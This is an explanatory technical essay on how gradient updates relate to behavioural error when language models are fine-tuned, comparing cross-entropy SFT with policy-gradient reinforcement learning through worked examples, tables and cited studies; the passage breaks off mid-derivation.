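# Why gradient updates scale with behavioural error in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

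## Errors, gradients and updates: the terms and a working example

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already predict text. At each step, a training program compares the model's output with the target output in the training data and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to narrow the gap. Some examples change the model a lot and others hardly at all. The usual explanation is that larger errors produce larger updates.

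That explanation works well for some kinds of training and fails for others. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of text-generation tasks. They trained each model separately by imitation of reference answers and by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In three of the benchmark's seven datasets, many inputs started with scores well below the best, and almost every answer the model was likely to give them was about equally bad. Reinforcement learning struggled to improve the answers to these inputs, while imitation did better. Both methods had plenty of error to correct, so the difference lies in how each converts an error into a change in the weights, not in the size of the error.

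### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities, each one computed given everything before it. The network does not produce the probabilities directly. It first produces one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

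probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

This makes a very small example possible. Suppose that a prompt has just two possible answers, one good and one bad, and let z be the good answer's logit minus the bad answer's. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, and the probability of the good answer is

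p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the same algebra to turn two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Three values of p are enough to follow most of what happens in training. The model is confidently wrong at p = 0.01 (z is about −4.6), equally likely to be right or wrong at p = 0.5 (z is 0), and nearly always right at p = 0.99 (z is about 4.6).

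Real answers have many tokens and countless alternatives, so the example is a simplification. It still keeps the sigmoid's shape, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, which causes most of the trouble. Raising z by one unit takes p from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.01 to about 0.027, or from 0.99 to 0.996.

### Loss, gradient descent and the stages of training

Training needs a single number to reduce, and that number is the loss. For text the standard choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target. In the two-answer example the loss is 4.6 at p = 0.01, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

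new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the scale of the step. It is usually much smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, which makes the step noisier but requires far less computation.

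The classic recipe for turning a text predictor into an assistant, which OpenAI set out with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applies cross-entropy to example answers, roughly 10,000 at that time. The prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not user queries. The second stage trains a separate reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model generates answers, the reward model gives each a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

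Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples and ended with RL on "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. By 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models and then distilling their skills into one. The basic kinds of training signal are still recognisable: an answer to copy, a pair of answers to rank, or a score for an answer the model produced itself.

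Behavioural error is the gap between the model's current behaviour and the target behaviour defined by the training signal, and its form depends on the signal. In SFT, it is one minus the probability the model gives the target token. For a reward model, it is the failure to score the preferred answer far enough above the rejected one. In RL, it is a shortfall in reward. If the good answer in the two-answer example earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, then p is also the policy's success rate, and the shortfall at p = 0.01 is 0.99. SFT would have the same error on this prompt, but the two methods do not necessarily produce the same gradient.

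### Four things that "a large update" can mean

Much confusion about error and update size comes from using one phrase for four quantities.

The logit gradient is the derivative of the training objective with respect to the logits. The error is easiest to see in this gradient, which for cross-entropy equals the predicted probabilities minus the target. The parameter gradient is the derivative of the objective with respect to the weights. The applied step is the actual change in the weights, after multiplication by the learning rate and any rescaling by the optimiser. The change in behaviour is the difference between the model's output probabilities before and after the step, on either the training prompt or another prompt.

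The chain rule of calculus connects the logit gradient to the parameter gradient. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table with one row per logit and one column per weight, in which each entry records how fast that logit moves when that weight moves. Let g be the logit gradient. Then

parameter gradient = Jᵀ g

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In words: to find how much the loss depends on a given weight, take each logit in turn, multiply the weight's effect on that logit by that logit's effect on the loss, and add up the results. With plain gradient descent the applied step is then −η Jᵀ g. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the update in this form and describes g as the "gap" between prediction and supervision.

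So the error is only one factor in the update. Suppose two prompts both have p = 0.01, but the Jacobian, the vector of derivatives of z with respect to the weights, has length 1 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Under cross-entropy, the logit gradient has size 0.99 on both, while the parameter gradient has size 0.99 on the first and about 0.2 on the second. A third prompt with p = 0.5 and a Jacobian of length 1 would have a parameter gradient of size 0.5, more than double that of the second prompt, even though its error is only about half as large. The claim that larger errors produce larger updates therefore needs the condition "for comparable Jacobians". The same factor appears in RL, where the upper bound that Razin and colleagues prove for the size of the gradient includes the norm of the Jacobian as a separate multiplier.

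The proportionality itself is old. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described Adaline, a pattern classifier about the size of a lunch pail, whose operator read the error off a meter and adjusted each of its 17 weights by enough to remove one seventeenth of that error. This became the Widrow-Hoff delta rule. In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the change to a weight is

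learning rate × (target − output) × input

and the two factors are already visible in it. Adaline's output before thresholding is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the derivative of that output with respect to a weight is just the input on that line. The input plays the part of the Jacobian.

Scaling the correction with the error was a design choice that not all early researchers made. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, contrast the delta rule with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule from the same year, which leaves the weights unchanged when the classification is correct and otherwise adds or subtracts the input at a fixed scale, however large the error. When Rumelhart and colleagues extended the delta rule to networks with several layers, the correction was no longer simply proportional to the error. Their error signal for an output unit is the difference between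 target and output multiplied by the slope of the unit's response. For a sigmoid unit with a target of 1, that signal is 0.125 when the output is 0.5 and only 0.0098 when the output is 0.01, so a unit that is almost completely wrong gets less than a tenth of the correction that an undecided one gets. This problem comes from combining squared error with a sigmoid, and using cross-entropy instead of squared error avoids it.

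### From the step to the change in behaviour

Even when the step grows with the error, the visible result may not grow. The table shows one step of plain gradient descent on cross-entropy for the two-answer example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a Jacobian of length 1 in all three cases.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of logit gradient | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Size of parameter gradient | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
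| Size of applied step | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Rise in log p | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.00001 |
| Rise in p | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.00001 |

The confidently wrong model takes a step about twice as large as the undecided model's, yet its probability of giving the good answer, p, rises by only roughly a twelfth as much. Out of a thousand sampled answers, the confidently wrong model would go from about 10 good ones to 11, and the undecided model from 500 to 512. Measured by log p, however, the confidently wrong model changes about four times as much as the undecided one. The appropriate scale depends on the purpose. p is useful for counting good answers, while log p is the natural measure of progress on the loss. A claim that training "changed behaviour more" on one prompt than another is therefore incomplete without the scale.

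The flat ends of the sigmoid cause this, and the effect also occurs with more than two answers. Ren, Shangmin Guo and Danica Sutherland worked out the change in a classifier's probabilities in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), and noted that it tends to shrink as the output distribution becomes more peaked. A model at p = 0.01 has a very peaked distribution, with the peak on the wrong answer.

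A step taken on one prompt also changes the output on others. Ren handles both effects with one formula. If the model trains on prompt x, the change in its log-probabilities on any prompt x′ is approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G is the logit gradient on the training prompt. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the Jacobian on x′ multiplied by the transposed Jacobian on x. It measures how much the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and it depends only on the model's current output on x′. In the table, the two prompts are the same, K equals 1, and A reduces to 1 − p. The formula leaves out terms of order η². Ren argues that these are negligible over one or a few steps if the learning rate is small, but acknowledges that they can matter over a long run.

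Ren's demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the network became more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but its output on an image of a 0 hardly changed. The error on the 4 was the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the other factors, mostly K.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this analysis to language models. They propose that it could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives a version of the formula for reinforcement learning, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows the chain from logit gradient to weights and back to logits as a step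 towards tracking alignment during training. Because the matrices become unwieldy for long answers, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of each response.

The error, G, is one of three factors in the formula, but it deserves most of the attention for two reasons. First, it changes the most during training. In Ren's digit experiments, the ranking of which digits influence which others stayed fairly stable after the first 30 or so of 1,000 passes through the data, whereas G typically changes a great deal. A small digit classifier is weak evidence about a large language model, and Ren presents the stability of K as an assumption that most of the thesis's results depend on. Second, for a given set of weights, G is the only factor in the formula that depends on the training objective, so replacing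 cross-entropy with expected reward, or with a loss on preference pairs, leaves A and K unchanged.

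## Derivation for supervised fine-tuning: the cross-entropy gradient is prediction minus target

Supervised fine-tuning is where the update follows the error most closely, and the reason takes only a few lines of calculus. Take one position in a reference answer. The model gives each token i in its vocabulary a logit zᵢ and a probability pᵢ. The target is a distribution over the same vocabulary, with yᵢ equal to 1 for the token in the reference answer and 0 for every other token. The cross-entropy between the two is

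L = −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ

All but one of the terms vanish, which leaves −log p, where p is the probability of the reference token.

Softmax gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ). Since the yᵢ add up to one, the loss becomes

L = log Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ yᵢzᵢ

Now differentiate with respect to a single logit zᵢ. The second term contributes −yᵢ. The first contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax formula again and so equals pᵢ. The logit gradient is therefore

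∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

or prediction minus target. Jackson (2020), in *A Justification of the Cross Entropy Loss*, derives it this way and treats the simplicity of the result as the argument for the loss. Mean squared error has the gradient "output minus target" when a model predicts a plain number, and cross-entropy has the same gradient when a model predicts a distribution through a softmax.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03, and the first is the reference token. The logit gradient is then −0.99, 0.90, 0.06, 0.03. Gradient descent raises the first token's logit, lowers the second's by nearly as much, and slightly lowers the other two. The gradient entries always sum to zero because the prediction and the target both sum to one.

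The chain rule gives the same result and shows why the formula is so simple. The slope of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, and the slope of p with respect to the reference token's own logit is p(1 − p). Their product is −(1 − p), because the p cancels. As p approaches 0, the softmax flattens like the low end of a sigmoid, but the logarithm steepens at the same rate. Up to an additive constant, −log p is the only function of p that gives this gradient.

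### How long the gradient is

The logit gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so comparing its size across examples requires a single length. Its squared length is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the rival tokens. Those rival probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares add up to the most when one rival holds all of that probability, and to the least when the rivals share it equally. This gives

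(1 − p)√(1 + 1/(V − 1)) ≤ length ≤ √2 (1 − p)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, prove both bounds. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the lower one is practically 1 − p. Adding up absolute values instead of squares removes even this small range, since the total is then exactly 2(1 − p), as *GAW-PO* (2026) points out. In the two-answer example there is only one rival, so the length over two separate logits is always √2(1 − p). Measured on the difference z, it is the plain 1 − p of the earlier table.

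The factor of √2 is small, but it makes the gradient larger where the reference token is less informative. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that a reference token can be unlikely for two reasons. The model may be unsure, in which case the reference is informative, or it may confidently prefer another wording that is just as good. At a given probability for the reference token, cross-entropy moves that token's logit equally in both cases. But the gradient over all the logits is up to 41% longer when the model confidently disagrees, because a single rival token holds most of the probability.

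The bounds also distinguish the update from the loss. The table gives both for five values of p, along with the gradient of squared error, which the next few paragraphs discuss.

| p | Loss, −log p | Cross-entropy gradient, 1 − p | Squared-error gradient, p(1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
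| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the gradient grows by only 1% because it is already close to its upper limit at p = 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so for unlikely tokens only the error predicts the size of the gradient. When p is close to 1, the loss and the error are almost equal, so either one predicts it.

Even the proportionality to error depends on the choice of loss. Yu and colleagues compare cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. In the two-answer example this is −z, so its gradient is −1 whether the model is right or wrong. For any vocabulary, the cross-entropy gradient is the negative log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p, so the two gradients point in the same direction and all of the dependence on error comes from the factor 1 − p.

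### Carrying the bounds to the weights

The upper bound on the logit gradient also limits the parameter gradient. Yu and colleagues show that the norm of the parameter gradient is at most √2(1 − p) times the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. A token the model already predicts with near certainty therefore cannot produce a large parameter gradient unless that factor is very large.

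The lower bound needs an extra assumption. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the weights can move the logits in every direction, by at least γ per unit change in the weights, and proves that the parameter gradient is then at least γ(1 − p). Its conclusion that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger parameter gradients is too strong, because a lower bound that rises with the error does not show which of two tokens has the larger gradient unless their Jacobians are comparable. The assumption can also fail when fine-tuning freezes the output layer and trains small matrices added elsewhere, as many runs do. The logits are then a fixed linear function of a hidden vector with perhaps a few thousand entries, so they cannot move in 100,000 independent directions. This makes γ zero, and the bound gives no information.

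Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove upper and lower bounds on the norm of the gradient with respect to each layer's activations, both proportional to 1 − p. The constants in these bounds multiply from layer to layer, so if the upper and lower constants differ by a factor of only 1.5 per layer, the bounds are more than 3,000 times apart after 20 layers. Their measurements are more persuasive. During reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, they sorted tokens into four groups by probability and found that the norm of the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p. Each token's gradient in this setting is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that the Jacobians in a real network can be similar enough across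 tokens for the gradient norm to roughly track the error.

### Why squared error stalls

Squared error on a sigmoid output has no logarithm to cancel the sigmoid's flat slope, which is why the error signal of Rumelhart and colleagues was so weak for badly wrong units. The loss is ½(1 − p)², so the gradient with respect to z has size p(1 − p)². As p falls from 1, this gradient grows until p reaches one third and then shrinks, so it is about as small at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9.

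In the two-answer example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a Jacobian of length 1, gradient descent from p = 0.01 takes about 56 steps to reach p = 0.5 with cross-entropy and about 1,150 with squared error. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes about 102 steps with cross-entropy and about 100,000 with squared error. A more extreme error therefore takes more steps to correct even with cross-entropy, because the logit has further to move and each step is hardly any larger.

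Chiasson gives a similar example with a single sigmoid neuron in *Chapter 3 of Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, lecture slides based on Michael Nielsen's textbook. The neuron's weight starts at 2, and it outputs 0.982 when the target is 0. The slope of the sigmoid there is about 0.018, so with a learning rate of 0.15, squared error changes the weight by about 0.003. Cross-entropy would change it by about 0.15. According to teaching notes from Willamette University, the only practical difference is that cross-entropy leaves out the slope factor.

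Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, compared the two losses on speech and handwriting recognition, using a softmax output with both. From random starting weights, the speech network got 30.9% of words wrong when trained with cross-entropy and 47.4% wrong with squared error, even after a search for better settings. Many misclassified examples had tiny gradients under squared error. On handwriting the gap was much smaller, 22.7% against 24.4%. One plausible reason is that the speech network chose among 4,500 classes and the handwriting network among only 79, so the correct class started out far less likely in the speech task, which makes the squared-error gradient smaller. The networks also differed in design, so this comparison can't show whether the number of classes caused the difference.

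Golik and colleagues then took the networks trained with cross-entropy and continued training them with squared error. Error rates fell slightly, to 30.5% on speech and 21.9% on handwriting. This fits the stalling explanation, since squared error hindered training at the start, when the network gave most correct answers very little probability.

This stall is one reason cross-entropy replaced squared error for classification, but cross-entropy isn't always better. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained With Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, squared error matched or beat cross-entropy in most of the language and speech experiments, and cross-entropy did only slightly better in vision.

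### Soft targets

The only property of the target that the derivation uses is that the yᵢ add up to one, so the gradient is still pᵢ − yᵢ when the target spreads its probability over several tokens. The gradient is then zero when the prediction matches that distribution.

Label smoothing is the simplest case. It moves a little of the target probability from the reference token to the others. Suppose the smoothed target in the two-answer example gives the good answer 0.9. At p = 0.01 the gradient has size 0.89, slightly less than without smoothing. At p = 0.9 it is zero, and at p = 0.99 its sign is reversed, so the update makes the good answer less likely. The loss at p = 0.9 is still 0.33, the lowest possible with this target, even though there is no update.

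With a hard target, the gradient 1 − p shrinks as the model becomes confident but never reaches zero at any finite logit, so training keeps widening the logit gap between the reference token and the other tokens. With the smoothed target, the gap stops growing at z = log 9, or about 2.2. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities, works like the smoothed target. The student's gradient reaches zero when its probabilities match the teacher's, including where the teacher is uncertain.

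Ordinary SFT data can also amount to a soft target. Suppose 60% of the reference answers to a common kind of prompt begin with "Yes" and 40% with "Certainly". Each target is hard, but the average gradient is zero when the model assigns the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Single examples still produce nonzero gradients at that point, with an error of 0.4 for each "Yes" and 0.6 for each "Certainly". As Jackson explains, cross-entropy is linear in the target, so one sampled label gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole distribution.

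Most prompts in a fine-tuning set, however, have only one reference answer, so there are no other references whose gradients could offset its own. Liu and colleagues object that the gradient pushes down every other token, including valid paraphrases. Adding more references did not reliably help in their pilot experiment. Training on three answers per prompt instead of one brought small gains on a mathematics benchmark, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 34.1% to 33.5%.

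### Whole answers

An answer of T tokens has T predictions, each with its own target. The usual SFT loss averages over them, so the parameter gradient is

(1/T) × (J₁ᵀg₁ + J₂ᵀg₂ + … + J_Tᵀg_T)

where g_t is prediction minus target at position t and J_t is the Jacobian there. The model predicts each token after the preceding tokens of the reference answer, not after its own output. A bad prediction early on therefore doesn't derail the later ones, and each position has an error of its own.

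Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the model assigns probability 0.99 to 95 of them and 0.05 to the other five. The 95 likely tokens have a combined error of 0.95, and the five unlikely ones have 4.75. If the Jacobians are comparable, those five tokens supply more than four fifths of the total gradient magnitude. *GAW-PO* describes the same imbalance in the summed gradient of a preferred answer, where a few unlikely tokens dominate the direction.

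Averaging also dilutes the hard tokens. The answer's mean error is only 0.057, and each hard token contributes 0.0095 to it. In a ten-token answer, a token at p = 0.5 would contribute 0.05, over five times as much, although its error is about half as large. The size of this effect depends on the averaging rule. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so a surprising token counts for less in a longer answer. Li and colleagues average the loss over all the response tokens in the collection, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its answer.

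These sums treat errors as plain numbers, but the gradients are vectors that pass through shared weights. Li and colleagues write out the first-order effect, in which the error at each position changes the logits at every position through the product of the two positions' Jacobians. This product is the kernel K of the previous section, applied between tokens instead of between prompts. It need not preserve signs, so an update that would raise a reference token's probability if computed from that token alone can lower it once the other 99 tokens' errors are added.

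That coupling may help to explain a result in *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, SFT shifted token probabilities along the entire response, while reinforcement learning substantially changed the probabilities of only a few tokens. If each token's probability moved only in response to its own error, SFT should have barely changed the tokens that the model already predicted confidently.

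A large error doesn't mean the token is important, either. When Liu and colleagues had another model sort the tokens of reference answers into essential and interchangeable ones, most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable. Tang and colleagues found a more mixed picture in biomedical papers, where names of biomedical entities made up 12.5% of the unlikely tokens scattered among likely ones, but 60.9% of those in long runs. Whether it helps to give unlikely tokens less weight in the loss therefore depends on which of these patterns the training data follows.

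A token can have a small gradient and still have mattered. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, then compared gradients to trace its answers back to the documents that had taught them. With cross-entropy, one such document ranked 582nd out of 1,000. The model had learned the fact, so the tokens stating it had p close to 1 and almost no gradient, and averaging hid what was left. Switching to negative log-odds, which removes the factor 1 − p, put the document first. In a harder test with 50 documents per fact and misleading distractors, a simple gradient comparison recovered 1% of the right documents. Negative log-odds raised this to 35%, keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. These scores were computed after training to trace data and don't measure updates, but they show that the error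 factor can almost completely hide a token the model has already learned from.

### The implicit 1/p weight

Several recent papers describe the SFT gradient in the language of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, imagine that the model samples its own answers and earns a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 for anything else. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y and y* for the reference. Then the direction of the SFT update is

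∇log π(y*) = average over sampled y of [reward(y) × (1/π(y)) × ∇log π(y)]

This looks like a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, except that each answer has an extra weight of 1/π(y). *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives the same weight for single tokens in pretraining and adds that, under this view, wrong tokens receive no explicit penalty. They lose probability only because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one.

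The weight does not make the gradient excessively large, as Li and colleagues explain. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.01, the weight is 100, but that answer turns up in only one sample out of 100. The two factors cancel, leaving the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which has size 0.99 in the two-answer example. The identity is therefore correct, but it doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the weight is a defect that makes the gradient excessively large and training unstable.

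SFT avoids this instability because it reads the reference answer from the dataset and computes the gradient exactly. Estimating the gradient by sampling answers from the model would be unstable, since most batches would contain no match and an occasional one would contain a match with a weight of 100.

The contrast is starker for long answers. A 100-token answer with p = 0.5 at every token has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so its implicit weight is about 10³⁰, but its gradient is still the sum of 100 modest terms. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that if the gradient of each logit with respect to the weights has norm at most B, then the gradient of one token's log-probability has norm at most 2B, and that of an H-token answer has norm at most 2HB. These bounds don't depend on how unlikely the token or answer is. The gradient can still be large if B is large.

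The 1/p weight is still useful for comparing objectives. Without it, the formula gives the gradient of expected reward, which at p = 0.01 has size 0.0099 in the two-answer example, a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient. They differ this much because the expected-reward gradient shrinks towards zero as p falls, while the cross-entropy gradient approaches its maximum.

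## Derivation for reinforcement learning: advantages, and why a confidently wrong model barely moves

Reinforcement learning has no reference answer to copy. It tries to raise the average reward over all the answers the model might give to a prompt:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) is that answer's reward. The reward comes from outside the model, so only π depends on the weights, and the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). No computer can add up a term for every possible answer. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

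∇J = average over sampled y of [r(y) × ∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms that adjust weights along this gradient.

Probabilities always sum to one, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples. Subtracting the same constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, although it can make the estimate from a few samples much less noisy. The usual constant, or baseline, is the expected reward on that prompt, and what remains is the advantage:

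A(y) = r(y) − J

The training program has to estimate J. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes one common way to do this, called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

### The logit gradient for one sampled answer

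Suppose each possible answer has a logit of its own, as in the two-answer example. The gradient of log π(y) is then the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed, so for one sampled answer

logit gradient = A(y) × (sampled answer − probabilities)

where "sampled answer" is a list with 1 for the answer the model gave and 0 for all the rest. Training moves the logits along this gradient, since it is raising a reward and not lowering a loss. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) writes out the same update.

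The bracket is target minus prediction, where the target is the model's own sampled answer. So an RL step is an SFT step on that answer, multiplied by the advantage, and a negative advantage reverses the step's direction.

If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03, and only the third is correct and earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.06. When the model samples the third answer, the advantage is 0.94 and the logits move in proportion to −0.01, −0.85, 0.88 and −0.03. When it samples the second answer, which it does 90% of the time, the advantage is −0.06 and the logits move in proportion to 0.0006, −0.006, 0.0036 and 0.0018. The correct answer's logit still rises, but by about 250 times less, and the logits of the other two wrong answers rise too.

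A real answer has many tokens but usually a single reward, and in the simplest methods every token in the answer gets the same advantage. A correct step in a failed proof therefore gets the same negative weight as the mistake that ruined it.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern of signs for single tokens under GRPO, a method that compares several answers to one prompt. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of the others. Since the model mostly samples tokens that were already likely, positive advantages tend to concentrate its probability, and negative ones tend to spread it out. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on only some of the tokens. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next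 tokens, ended at about 0.015 when they used only tokens with non-negative advantages and 0.88 when they used only those with non-positive ones. Entropy affects the size of later updates, because a model whose answers are all alike earns almost the same reward for each, which leaves little advantage of either sign.

### What kind of error an advantage is

The SFT error, 1 − p, measures the model's distance from the target, whereas an advantage measures how much better or worse an answer did than the model usually does on that prompt. The advantage doesn't compare the answer with the best possible one.

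In the two-answer example at p = 0.01, a bad answer has an advantage of only −0.01, because the expected reward was 0.01. At p = 0.99, the same answer has an advantage of −0.99. The same applies to graded rewards. An essay with a reward of 0.4 has an advantage of 0.1 if the model averages 0.3 on that prompt, and −0.1 if it averages 0.5. The advantage compares the reward with that average, not with the 1 that a perfect essay would earn.

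Advantages average to zero over the model's own samples, however bad the model is, but their average size varies. For right-or-wrong rewards it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of success. This is about 0.02 at p = 0.01, 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 0.02 again at p = 0.99. A model that fails 99% of the time therefore has the same average advantage size as one that succeeds 99% of the time, even though its shortfall in reward is 0.99 rather than 0.01.

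### The two-answer example: p(1 − p)

Let z again be the good answer's logit minus the bad one's. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p.

When the model samples the good answer, the advantage is 1 − p, and the gradient for z is (1 − p)². When it samples the bad answer, the advantage is −p, and the gradient is (−p) × (−p), or p². Both push z upwards. The model samples the good answer with probability p and the bad one with probability 1 − p, so the expected gradient is

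p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Gradient for z | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sampling the good answer, (1 − p)² | 0.9801 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| After sampling the bad answer, p² | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.9801 |
| Expected reward, p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Cross-entropy, 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The expected-reward gradient is p times the cross-entropy gradient, so at p = 0.01 it is a hundred times smaller. RL's expected gradient is largest on prompts where the model is undecided.

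The gradient is weak at p = 0.01 because the model samples the good answer only once in a hundred tries on average. When it does, the update is 0.98, practically the same as under SFT.

The 99 bad answers contribute little to learning, partly because each has an advantage of only −0.01. But even if the reward were −1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, with no baseline, the gradient after a failure would still be only 0.01, because the derivative of log(1 − p) with respect to z is −p. When the bad answer is nearly certain, its log-probability is close to its maximum of zero and hardly changes with the logits. Penalising a near-certain answer therefore produces a much smaller gradient than giving a rare answer a reward of equal size.

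Under this scheme the failures supply all of the expected gradient, and the total is still 0.0099. If good answers earn 1 and bad ones 0, a baseline of b makes the failures supply a fraction b of the total. Changing the baseline shifts the expected gradient between rare large updates and common tiny ones without changing the total.

The gradient on such a prompt also varies widely around its expected value. If the program samples 16 answers at p = 0.01, all 16 are bad 85% of the time. RLOO then subtracts an average reward of zero from each answer's reward of zero, so the prompt contributes no gradient. A group with exactly one good answer gives a gradient of 0.0625, about six times the expected value.

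### The same factor for real answers

The factor p(1 − p) isn't peculiar to a model with two answers. For any right-or-wrong reward, Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove that

∇p = p(1 − p) × (g₊ − g₋)

where p is the chance that the model's answer to the prompt is correct, g₊ is the average of ∇log π(y) over its correct answers, and g₋ is the same average over its incorrect ones. They call the difference the Gradient Gap. It is also the gradient of the log-odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)], and in the two-answer example it equals 1. In a real network it plays the part that the Jacobian plays under cross-entropy, so p(1 − p) predicts which of two prompts has the larger gradient only if their gaps are comparable.

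Dividing ∇p by p gives ∇log p, so the 1/p weight that separates SFT from RL applies to whole prompts too, as *RL2ML* (2026) sets out. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the difference with a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

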